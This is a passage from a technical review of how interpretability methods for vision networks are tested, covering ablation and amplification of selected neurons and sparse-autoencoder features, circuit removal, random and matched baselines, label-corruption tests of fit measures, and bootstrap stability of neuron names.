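Shi and colleagues compared five selection rules by using each to pick five neurons for every ImageNet class, then doubling those neurons' activations or setting them to zero. The neurons came from the last stage of ResNet-50 and the tenth layer of two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and CLIP's image encoder. CLIP classifies a picture by finding the class name that fits it best. Before the changes, the three models' accuracies were 80.14%, 80.32% and 61.12%, respectively. Besides the methods already described, the comparison includes V-Interp, which uses a language model that accepts images to describe the patches that most activate each neuron. It then selects the neurons whose descriptions are closest to the class name.

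The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Method | ResNet-50, doubled | ResNet-50, zeroed | ViT-B/16, doubled | ViT-B/16, zeroed | CLIP, doubled | CLIP, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICLIP | +5.32 | −17.24 | +0.18 | −0.04 | +1.10 | −1.50 |
| CLIP-Dissect | +3.05 | −12.31 | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −1.16 |
| Act-Values | +2.27 | −8.98 | −0.19 | −1.43 | −8.05 | −23.30 |
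| V-Interp | +1.71 | −8.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.29 | −0.14 |
| Network Dissection | +0.78 | −2.95 | +0.35 | −0.37 | +0.23 | −0.88 |

In ResNet-50, doubling the activations of the neurons chosen by each of the five methods raised accuracy, and zeroing them lowered it. MICLIP's neurons had the largest effect in both tests. Doubling them raised accuracy by 5.32 points, equal to 27% of the network's errors, and zeroing them lowered it by 17.24 points, equal to 22% of its correct answers. The gain is smaller in points because the network had fewer errors to correct than correct answers to lose.

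Act-Values, the ranking by mean activation, identifies final-layer neurons almost perfectly, but in these tests on ResNet-50 it does about half as much damage as MICLIP. It would rank first in both transformers if judged by removal alone. In CLIP, zeroing its neurons lowers accuracy by 23.30 points, but doubling them also lowers it by 8.05. Amplifying neurons that specifically support a class should help. The most likely explanation is that the rule picks neurons that are large on every image, so changing them in either direction disturbs the whole network. Accuracy on other classes would test this, but Shi and colleagues don't report it.

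#### Where MICLIP's lead comes from

In ResNet-50, nearly all of MICLIP's lead over CLIP-Dissect comes from training on predicted labels. Shi and colleagues trained one version of MICLIP without the labels and another on the labels alone. Removing the neurons found by the version without labels caused a drop of 12.63 points, compared with 17.98 for the version trained on labels alone and 12.31 for CLIP-Dissect.

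Using the labels is reasonable to find neurons for the network's own classes, but less helpful for other concepts. Shi and colleagues also tested CLIP on texture categories that MICLIP had not seen in training. CLIP's original accuracy on them was 44.80%. Doubling the chosen neurons' activations raised accuracy by 0.69 points for the version without labels and 0.38 for the full method. It lowered accuracy by 2.60 points for the version with labels alone, although that figure varied a lot between runs. Removing the neurons lowered accuracy by 5.18, 0.91 and 0.53 points respectively. Someone looking for the neurons behind "striped" would probably do better without the labels.

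#### Missing comparisons

Neither the main tables nor the appendices report the effect of removing five random neurons, but the weaker methods provide a rough substitute. Removing the neurons Network Dissection picked lowered ResNet-50's score by only 2.95 points, so removing five arbitrary neurons is unlikely to lower it by 17.

Shi and colleagues cite FALCON but don't test it. FALCON's usual threshold leaves far too few neurons in a supervised ResNet-50 to supply five suitable ones for each of 1,000 classes. V-Interp is the closest substitute, since it also describes each neuron from its strongest responses and then searches the descriptions. V-Interp's loss of 8.04 points in ResNet-50 suggests this approach finds some neurons the network uses, but fewer than CLIP-Dissect's table of scores does. The two methods also describe neurons differently, so the gap isn't due to the search alone.

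### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to express a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions, chosen from a large set that it also learns. Each direction, called an SAE feature, can involve many neurons, so it may match a single concept even when no individual neuron does.

The version that Shi and colleagues use keeps only the k largest features:

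f = Top-k(W_enc · (a − b))

â = W_dec · f + b

Here a is the list of activations, f is the list of feature values, â is the rebuilt list of activations, and the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the constants b come from training. To remove a feature, the user sets its entry in f to zero before rebuilding. Doubling works the same way. With five SAE features per class instead of five neurons, accuracy changed as follows:

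| Method | ResNet-50, doubled | ResNet-50, zeroed | ViT-B/16, doubled | ViT-B/16, zeroed | CLIP, doubled | CLIP, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICLIP | +3.89 | −10.99 | +5.57 | −32.04 | +5.88 | −17.70 |
| CLIP-Dissect | +2.27 | −7.30 | +5.04 | −27.78 | +4.85 | −11.05 |
| Act-Values | +4.34 | −11.98 | +3.68 | −22.77 | +0.43 | −15.94 |
| V-Interp | +0.91 | −2.88 | +1.90 | −7.55 | +1.33 | −2.83 |
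| Network Dissection | +0.02 | −0.08 | +1.12 | −4.03 | +0.50 | −1.99 |

In ViT-B/16, switching off MICLIP's five features causes a drop of 32.04 points, while switching off its five neurons causes a drop of 0.04. The layer clearly holds information that the classes depend on, but that information doesn't correspond to single neurons. Methods that name neurons one at a time are therefore poorly suited to this layer, even if the names are good.

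The two interventions aren't the same size, though. Zeroing five neurons changes five of the layer's 768 coordinates, while removing five features can change all of them. A fairer comparison would match the total change in activation.

SAE features aren't better than neurons in every network. In ResNet-50, switching off the features MICLIP picked did less damage than switching off the neurons it picked, and Act-Values beat MICLIP both at switching off and at turning up. This is probably partly because ResNet-50 sets negative activations to zero neuron by neuron, which favors storing information in individual neurons. A transformer doesn't do this to the running total it passes from layer to layer.

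Shi and colleagues also applied SAE features to the vision part of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. LLaVA's accuracy on ImageNet classes was only 11.78% when it had to choose from a list of all 1,000 names. Doubling MICLIP's features raised accuracy by 1.11 points, and zeroing them lowered it by 1.87 points. Doing the same to CLIP-Dissect's features had almost no effect.

#### Are the features real?

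*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) compares the images that most activate neurons and SAE features in CLIP. The neurons respond to several unrelated things, while selected features match blond hair, land or water backgrounds, and pictures of text. *SALVE* (2025) found SAE features in ViT-B/16 that are active mainly on one class. Heatmaps for the "church" and "English springer" features cover the building and the dog. These examples help explain why five features can matter more than five neurons, but the pictures in both papers don't show what a typical feature looks like.

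*Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) includes the random control missing from the MICLIP tables. Removing the features most often active on a class had a large effect on accuracy, while removing random features had no significant effect until many were removed. Even with no features removed, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions lowered accuracy from 68.25% to 64.82%. Tests of SAE features should therefore measure changes from the network with reconstructed activations, or their results will include this loss. Reconstruction loss can't explain much of MICLIP's result in ResNet-50, where removing the features chosen by Network Dissection lowered accuracy by only 0.08 points.

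Successful editing doesn't prove that training found meaningful directions. In a language model, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared a fully trained SAE with one whose output directions stayed fixed at random values. The trained SAE scored 0.720 on causal editing, and the one with random directions still scored 0.562. In CLIP, the paper compared images for trained and random SAEs by eye. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 were clearer, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

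### Removing circuits

Cao and colleagues tested NeurFlow's core neurons on 50 classes in ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, with up to 4, 8 or 16 core neurons per target. They removed either the core neurons or every other neuron in the layer, and ran both tests with equal numbers of random neurons for comparison. Accuracy consistently fell more when they removed core neurons than when they removed random ones, and it stayed far higher when they kept only core neurons. The difference was greatest in a late layer of GoogLeNet, where removing the core neurons brought accuracy nearly to zero and removing random ones had little effect. When only the core neurons remained, accuracy was less stable with 4 per target than with 16.

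They also tested whether 16 neurons were enough by adding 50% more, chosen by a different importance score. This barely improved the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept, which suggests that the selected set contains most of what is needed from those layers to recognize the class.

NeurFlow's analysis of "bee" links the names of neuron groups to their effects. Many images that ResNet-50 wrongly labelled "bee" strongly activated its groups for pink petals and green backgrounds. Removing either group changed the probabilities drastically and the prediction was no longer "bee", while removing random neurons made a negligible difference. When Cao and colleagues removed each group, the images whose "bee" score fell most showed the feature in the group's name. This is stronger evidence than Kalibhat and colleagues' untested explanation of the goose mistaken for a wing.

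Kwon and colleagues removed all the neurons in the circuits they found for an image. These are the average class scores over 100 images:

| Neurons removed | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VGG19 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| in the circuits | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |
| same number outside the circuits | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |
| same number at random | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |

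Circuit neurons have a far larger effect than the others in all four networks. The method never uses the class score to find them, so the way they are selected does not guarantee this result. But the circuits start from neurons that are unusually active on the image, while many random neurons are probably close to zero already, so removing those random neurons changes little. Random neurons with activations similar to those of the circuit neurons would be a better control.

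ResNet-50 misclassified a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Zeroing a circuit associated with soccer balls raised the schipperke score, and so did doubling a circuit associated with schipperkes. The two results are consistent, but a single photograph can't show how often such repairs work.

### How much of the effect comes from the strongest images?

Oikarinen and Weng asked how much of a neuron's effect falls on the images that activate it most. They zeroed every neuron in ResNet-50, one at a time, and measured its impact on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Impact is the average of the neuron's effects on accuracy and on loss, each as a fraction of the network's total. They then added up the absolute impacts:

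| Images with the highest activation | Share of impact, all layers | Share of impact, last block |
|---|---|---|
| top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| top 100 (0.2%) | 1.52% | 2.01% |
| top 1,000 (2%) | 10.22% | 13.59% |
| top 5,000 (10%) | 31.42% | 39.38% |
| top 25,000 (50%) | 77.46% | 84.55% |

Each of the top 100 images has nearly 8 times the impact of an average image overall and 10 times in the last block. But they are so few that the remaining images account for over 98% of the total impact. MILAN names neurons from the top 15 images alone, and CLIP-Dissect from the top 100.

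Setting a neuron to zero probably makes the top images' share of the total effect look smaller. If the neuron's activation is about 2.8 on every image, zeroing it disturbs ordinary images as well as the strongest ones. Setting it to its mean instead would barely affect ordinary images, so more of the total effect would come from the unusual ones.

Oikarinen and Weng do use the mean in another test. They replaced a neuron's activation with a value predicted from its description and computed

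score = 1 − (total change in loss with predicted activations) / (total change in loss with the neuron fixed at its mean)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0. In the last block of ResNet-50, the average scores were 0.014 for MILAN, 0.017 for Network Dissection, 0.022 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.073 for the best version of Linear Explanations, which can use up to ten concepts per neuron. These descriptions are therefore almost no help in reproducing a neuron's effect on the network.

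However, this scale gives low scores even to descriptions that predict a neuron moderately well. If the change in loss is proportional to the error in the activation, a description whose predictions have correlation ρ with the neuron's activations should score roughly 1 − √(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.38, about what Linear Explanations achieved, gives 0.07, and a correlation of 0.5 gives only 0.13. The low scores are therefore consistent with the weak correlations and aren't a separate failure.

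### Why a small or large effect can mislead

Redundancy can hide a neuron's role, as in the earlier example where either p or q was enough. Dropout can encourage redundancy by switching off random neurons during training, so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second face network with dropout on its filters and found it more robust to losing important filters, although removing the top 30 still destroyed its performance. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that small networks differing only in their random starting weights varied in how selectively they represented some classes. A null result in one network may therefore not hold in another with the same design.

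Specialisation can also shift to another layer. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing single neurons from that layer did much less damage to individual classes, but removing neurons from the previous layer did more. Someone who tested only the last layer might conclude that the network had no specialised neurons.

Compensation can also happen without retraining. The layer name that Shi and colleagues give for ResNet-50 refers to a shortcut, a path that carries activations around a block of layers and adds them to the block's output. If they changed only the shortcut, the block still received the original activations and could pass on some of the information removed from the shortcut. The table could then understate the importance of those neurons.

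Zeroing also misses neurons whose inactivity helps the network classify an image correctly. If the border collie neuron that Hesse and colleagues found is already at zero on Leonberger photographs, zeroing it changes nothing, even though activating it might make the network mistake the dog for a border collie. To find such neurons, researchers have to add a fixed amount to the activation, since doubling zero has no effect either.

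Large effects can be misleading when the altered activations are unlike anything the network normally receives. A vision transformer rescales each set of activations by its own spread before using it. Zeroing a neuron with a very large activation therefore changes the rescaled values of all the others, which may partly explain why Act-Values did so much damage in CLIP. Fixing neurons at their means, as Ghorbani and Zou did, reduces this problem for each neuron, but fixing many at once can still create a combination of activations that no real image produces. Doubling a neuron's activation can also push it beyond its normal range, so if accuracy doesn't improve, that doesn't prove the neuron is irrelevant. Trying several smaller increases would show whether accuracy rises before it falls.

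## Random baselines and other checks on the measures

A large effect or a high score is evidence for a method only if chance would rarely produce one like it. Researchers can introduce chance at four points, and each control tests something different:

| What is random | What stays the same | What it means if the real version does better |
|---|---|---|
| the neurons selected for a class | their number and the intervention | the selection rule finds neurons that matter more than others |
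| the neurons in a group | the number of images | these particular neurons belong together |
| the name attached to each neuron | the neurons and the list of names | the names fit their own neurons |
| the network's weights | the network's design and the method | the result depends on what the network learned |

### Stronger opponents than random neurons

Shi and colleagues selected five neurons per class, and the last stage of a ResNet-50 has 2,048. If 50 of these matter for "zebra", five neurons drawn at random would include none of them about 88% of the time, so most draws would have almost no effect on the class. A rule that found a single useful neuron would usually beat them. Comparing a rule with random draws can therefore show that the choice of neurons matters, but not that the rule is better than ranking by mean activation.

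Stronger controls use neurons that resemble the selected ones. To match for activation, a researcher sorts the neurons by their mean activation on zebra images and replaces each selected neuron with a random one close to it in the list. If removing the selected neurons still does more damage, their high activation doesn't fully explain the difference. Matching penultimate-layer neurons by their weight for "zebra" tests whether the selection rule adds anything beyond those weights.

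Matching on both at once can remove the effect being tested. In the penultimate layer, neurons matched on both make the same average contribution as the selected ones, so switching them off would lower the average zebra score by the same amount. The effects on other classes could still differ.

Random interventions sometimes have large effects. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits made of connections between the components of a vision transformer, instead of individual neurons. They suppressed weapon-related activity in CLIP along the circuits for three kinds of gun, then measured how often the model matched harmless photographs with captions containing inserted danger words. The rate fell from 11.68% to about 5%, but it also fell to about 9% when they used the same number of random connections. The reduction from random connections was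 about two-fifths as large as the reduction from the circuits. If they had compared the circuits only with the unaltered model, that part of the effect would have seemed specific to the circuits.

### Random names and random weights

A wrong name can score well on a single neuron by luck. In *CoSy*'s check on final-layer neurons, random names had an average AUC just below 0.5, but the standard deviation was 0.21 to 0.23. An AUC of 0.7 for one neuron is therefore weak evidence that its name is right. Averaging over 50 neurons reduces the standard error to about 0.03, so the score works much better for comparing methods than for checking individual names.

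*CoSy* took its random names from ImageNet's classes, which an image generator can usually depict, unlike MILAN's "white areas". A fairer baseline would shuffle the tested method's own names among the neurons. For MILAN, this would keep the vocabulary the same, and so the difficulty of depicting it. The difference between the original and shuffled scores would then measure how well the names fit their own neurons.

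Running a method on a network with random weights tests whether its results depend on training. Some neurons in an untrained network will still respond to brightness or colour, and CLIP can find words for almost any set of images. If FALCON found as many plausible names in an untrained network as in a trained one, the names would be poor evidence that training had produced those concepts.

### The missing control for FALCON's groups

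Kalibhat and colleagues support their claim about groups with examples in which the images that two neurons share have a clearer theme than the images for either neuron. But requiring a second neuron to be active makes the images more alike in some respects, whatever the two neurons respond to.

In a ResNet, FALCON's normalised activations are never negative, so if one neuron exceeds the threshold α on two images, the dot product of the images' activation vectors must be greater than α². If two neurons exceed α on both images, it must be greater than 2α². For SimCLR, where α is 0.34, the second neuron raises the guaranteed minimum from 0.12 to 0.23. Images that share two such neurons will often have higher CLIP similarity too, because CLIP's similarity scores are likely to correlate to some extent with the network's.

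The second neuron also leaves fewer images, which makes their measured average similarity less reliable, since 11 images form 55 pairs and 100 images form 4,950. Small sets are therefore more likely to pass a similarity cut-off by luck, even though having fewer images doesn't by itself raise their true average similarity. People may also find it easier to see a common theme in a dozen pictures than in a hundred.

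Random pairs of neurons and image sets of equal size would show how much of the improvement remains, but Kalibhat and colleagues report neither. Random pairs are hard to use with FALCON's threshold because two arbitrary neurons seldom exceed it together. If each exceeds α on 50 of the 50,000 probe images, independently of the other, the expected overlap is 0.05 images. Ranking the images avoids this problem:

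1. Take every pair of neurons, i and j, that exceed α together on more than 10 images, before CLIP rejects any. Let n be the number of images they share.
2. Replace j with random neurons that have a similar mean activation on neuron i's highly activating images. For each replacement, take the n of those images on which it is most active.
3. For comparison, also take n of neuron i's highly activating images at random, and the n that activate neuron i most.
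4. Show the sets to judges who don't know where they came from, and ask whether the images share a visible feature and what it is.
5. Test the judges' descriptions on new photographs, to see whether they predict which ones activate both neurons.

The ranking in step 2 would pick exactly the real pair's n images for j, so all the sets are comparable. Using judges avoids measuring the groups with CLIP, which also selected them. The error bars should come from resampling neurons, because many pairs will share a neuron and so won't be independent.

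The results might look like these invented figures:

| Set of n images from neuron i | Sets that judges find coherent |
|---|---|
| random | 40% |
| highest activation of neuron i | 55% |
| highest activation of a random partner | 58% |
| highest activation of the real partner | 80% |

Here the real partner improves on random images by 40 percentage points, and a random partner improves on them by 18. The 22-point difference would support the claim about groups. If the real partner did no better than a random one, any second neuron would work as well. If it did no better than neuron i's strongest images, raising the threshold for single neurons would work as well as grouping.

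### Testing the measures of fit

The measures that researchers use to score names can also be faulty. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 of them by starting with a correct concept and damaging its labels in two ways:

- The missing-labels test removes each positive label with a probability of one half. The concept then covers too little, like the name "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats.
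- The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random images until there are about twice as many. The concept then covers too much, like "animal" for a neuron that responds only to dogs.

The score should fall in both cases. They required it to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in every test. They used units from vision and language models, as well as simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

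Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the 50 zebra photographs among 50,000 images. If half the zebra labels are missing, IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 and the correlation falls from 1 to 0.71. Doubling the number of labels by wrongly labeling another 50 images as zebras has the same effect. Accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron and the label agree, stays at 0.999 or above in both tests, because nearly all the images have neither zebras nor high activations.

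Scoring only highly activating images fails because it measures only recall over those images, which labels on inactive images can't affect. All 50 active images still have the label after extra labels are added to inactive ones, so recall stays at 1.

These are the shares of real units for which the score fell:

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
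| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| AUC, as in *CoSy* | 52.8% | 100.0% | fails |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |
| Correlation on top and random images | 87.8% | 60.3% | fails |

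AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises the trade-off between precision and recall over all cut-offs. The F1 score combines the two at a single cut-off. Most of the failures involve rare concepts, where the few images that contain the concept have little influence on the score.

Both scores that *CoSy* uses fail the missing-labels test. In the zebra example, removing half the labels lowers the AUC only from 1 to 0.9998, because the 25 unlabelled zebras are a tiny part of the comparison set. Oikarinen and colleagues find that tests with generated images generally share this weakness, because a prompt labels only the images made from it.

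Adding a few random images to the top ones doesn't solve the problem with recall. The last row of the table uses 25 images from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 drawn at random. If the extra labels are on 50 of 50,000 images, the 25 random images will include one of those 50 only about 2.5% of the time.

In another test, Oikarinen and colleagues used each measure to score correct and incorrect neuron-concept pairs for neurons whose function they knew. They measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones, on a scale where chance is about 0 and a perfect ranking is 1. Correlation averaged 0.877, cosine similarity 0.867, AUPRC 0.841, and F1 and IoU both 0.814. Recall still reached 0.672, probably because many incorrect concepts are unrelated to the neuron and so have low recall.

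These results give a reason to use correlation in the human study, regardless of which naming method it favours. But passing both label tests is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes both, yet it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation, which may be unrelated to the concept.

### Explanations built from random concepts

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, applied a similar check to explanations of class scores. The methods they studied describe each class by a few directions in the layer before the scores, and give each direction an importance. To find out whether such an explanation is faithful, a researcher rebuilds the class scores from it and compares them with the network's own. Their measure, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), does this with a weighted sum:

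estimated score(c) = Σ over concepts k of importance(c,k) · strength of concept k on the image

SURF compares the estimates with the network's output for every class. One of its two error measures is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities. It ranges from 0, for a perfect match, to 1.

For a perfect explanation, Kumar and Ahuja used the final layer's own weights. They then made the importances random, and finally the directions as well. The error should grow as more of the explanation becomes random. On a ResNet-50 that classifies everyday objects, the average probability errors were:

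| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-SHAP-Eval | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ICE-Eval | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

C-SHAP-Eval, an earlier measure, gives the fully random explanation by far the best score. It trains an extra network with about a million parameters to rebuild the layer's activations from the concepts, so a good score may come from this training instead of the explanation. ICE-Eval, another earlier measure, doesn't use the importances, so its score stays the same when they are random.

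SURF passes, partly because its weighted sum has the same form as the final layer, so that layer's weights are bound to get a perfect score. Its probability error barely separates the two random explanations. Its other error measure, the average error in the class scores, separates them more clearly, at 2.70 and 3.17.

The same experiment shows that reproducing the predicted class is weak evidence of a good explanation. With random importances, the SURF estimate still matched the network's top class on 97.5% of images, despite a probability error of 0.862. Among real explanations with five concepts per class, those from ICE matched the top class on 98.9% of images but had a probability error of 0.628. Sparse autoencoders had the lowest error of the seven methods, at 0.195.

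SURF works only at the final linear layer, which is also where FALCON multiplies activations by class weights. A researcher could keep the contributions of the neurons FALCON names, replace every other neuron's contribution with its average, and measure how much the class scores change. About 14 of 2,048 neurons pass FALCON's rule in a supervised ResNet-50, so the change would probably be large. Repeating the test with random sets of 14 neurons would show whether FALCON's neurons still preserve the scores better than chance.

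### Repeating the search on other images

A name is hard to trust if a slightly different set of images would have produced another one. Yan and colleagues measure this with the bootstrap. They draw images from the probe dataset with replacement until they have a new dataset of the same size, which leaves out about 37% of the original images and repeats others. They then name each neuron again and do this 100 times. These are their averages:

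| Method and result | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect: frequency of the most common name | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Network Dissection: frequency of the most common name | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| CLIP-Dissect: names needed to cover 90% of runs | 3.11 | 5.93 | 5.61 |
| Network Dissection: names needed to cover 90% of runs | 2.08 | 1.34 | 6.99 |

A single run of CLIP-Dissect on ViT-B/16 would give a neuron's most common name only about half the time. Some of this instability may be harmless, since two of the names could be near-synonyms. A method can also be stable without being accurate, as it would be if it called every neuron "white". But checking stability takes little extra time. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base, 100 repetitions added only about 30% to the running time, because the networks processed the images only once.

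FALCON's selection rule is likely to be unstable for neurons that barely pass. Passing requires more than 10 highly activating images. If a neuron has 11 and α stays the same, it will pass in only about 54% of resampled datasets if repeated images count, and in less than 1% if they don't.

Yan and colleagues also derive how far a measured similarity can be from its true value. For accuracy, the margin that holds for all the concepts at once is

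margin = √( log(2·|C| / δ) / (2n) )

where |C| is the number of concepts, n is the number of images and δ is the accepted chance of error. With 20,000 concepts, 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.012. For IoU, only images that activate the neuron or contain the concept count towards n. If there are 100 of these, the margin is 0.26. Accuracy is therefore easy to estimate but fails the label tests, while IoU passes them but needs many more images of a rare concept. The margins are worst-case bounds, so typical errors will be smaller.

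#### Circuits for the same class

The neurons or connections selected for a class can also change with the images used. Żukowska and colleagues searched for each class's circuit 20 times, each time with a different sample of 128 photographs. Pairs of circuits for the same class had an IoU of 0.6 to 0.8, measured over their connections. At that overlap, two circuits with 100 connections each would share between 75 and 89 of them.

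This is far more than chance would produce, since two random circuits that each kept 10% of a network's connections would have an overlap of only about 0.05. Some connections were also stable, with 34.5% of those found for a class appearing in at least 90% of the runs. But a single run shows only part of what the network can use.

Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy, meaning that several overlapping circuits can do the same job. Sampling must explain some of them too, because the overlap rose steadily as they increased the sample from 8 photographs to 128. Lists of neurons for a class can also rest on few images. Ghorbani and Zou, for example, used 25 for "carousel". Repeating the selection on resampled images and reporting how often each neuron appears would show which neurons are chosen reliably.

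### Neurons that recur in other networks

A stricter test of stability changes the network as well. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons with similar activations in separately trained models. For vision, they compared image generators with models such as OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on 50,000 generated images. Two neurons match if each has its highest correlation with the other. Untrained networks produced very few matches, and the number did not change consistently with network size, so the matching procedure alone can't explain the result.

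They then compared five sets of 100 shared neurons with matched sets of unshared neurons from the same model, which is a stronger control than drawing from the whole network. They used GPT-5.4, a language model that accepts images, to judge whether the 20 images that most activated each neuron showed a single coherent feature. The proportion of coherent neurons rose with model size among the shared neurons and fell among the unshared ones. A neuron's recurrence in another network is therefore a useful sign that it can be named, at least from its strongest responses.

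The number of shared neurons grew more slowly than the networks, roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At that rate, a 15-fold increase in the total, from 40,000 to 600,000, produces only about 4 to 7 times as many shared neurons. A random draw from a larger model will therefore contain a smaller proportion of shared neurons, and the unshared ones are less coherent. This makes random neurons an easier baseline for naming methods to beat as networks grow, so matched controls matter more in large models.
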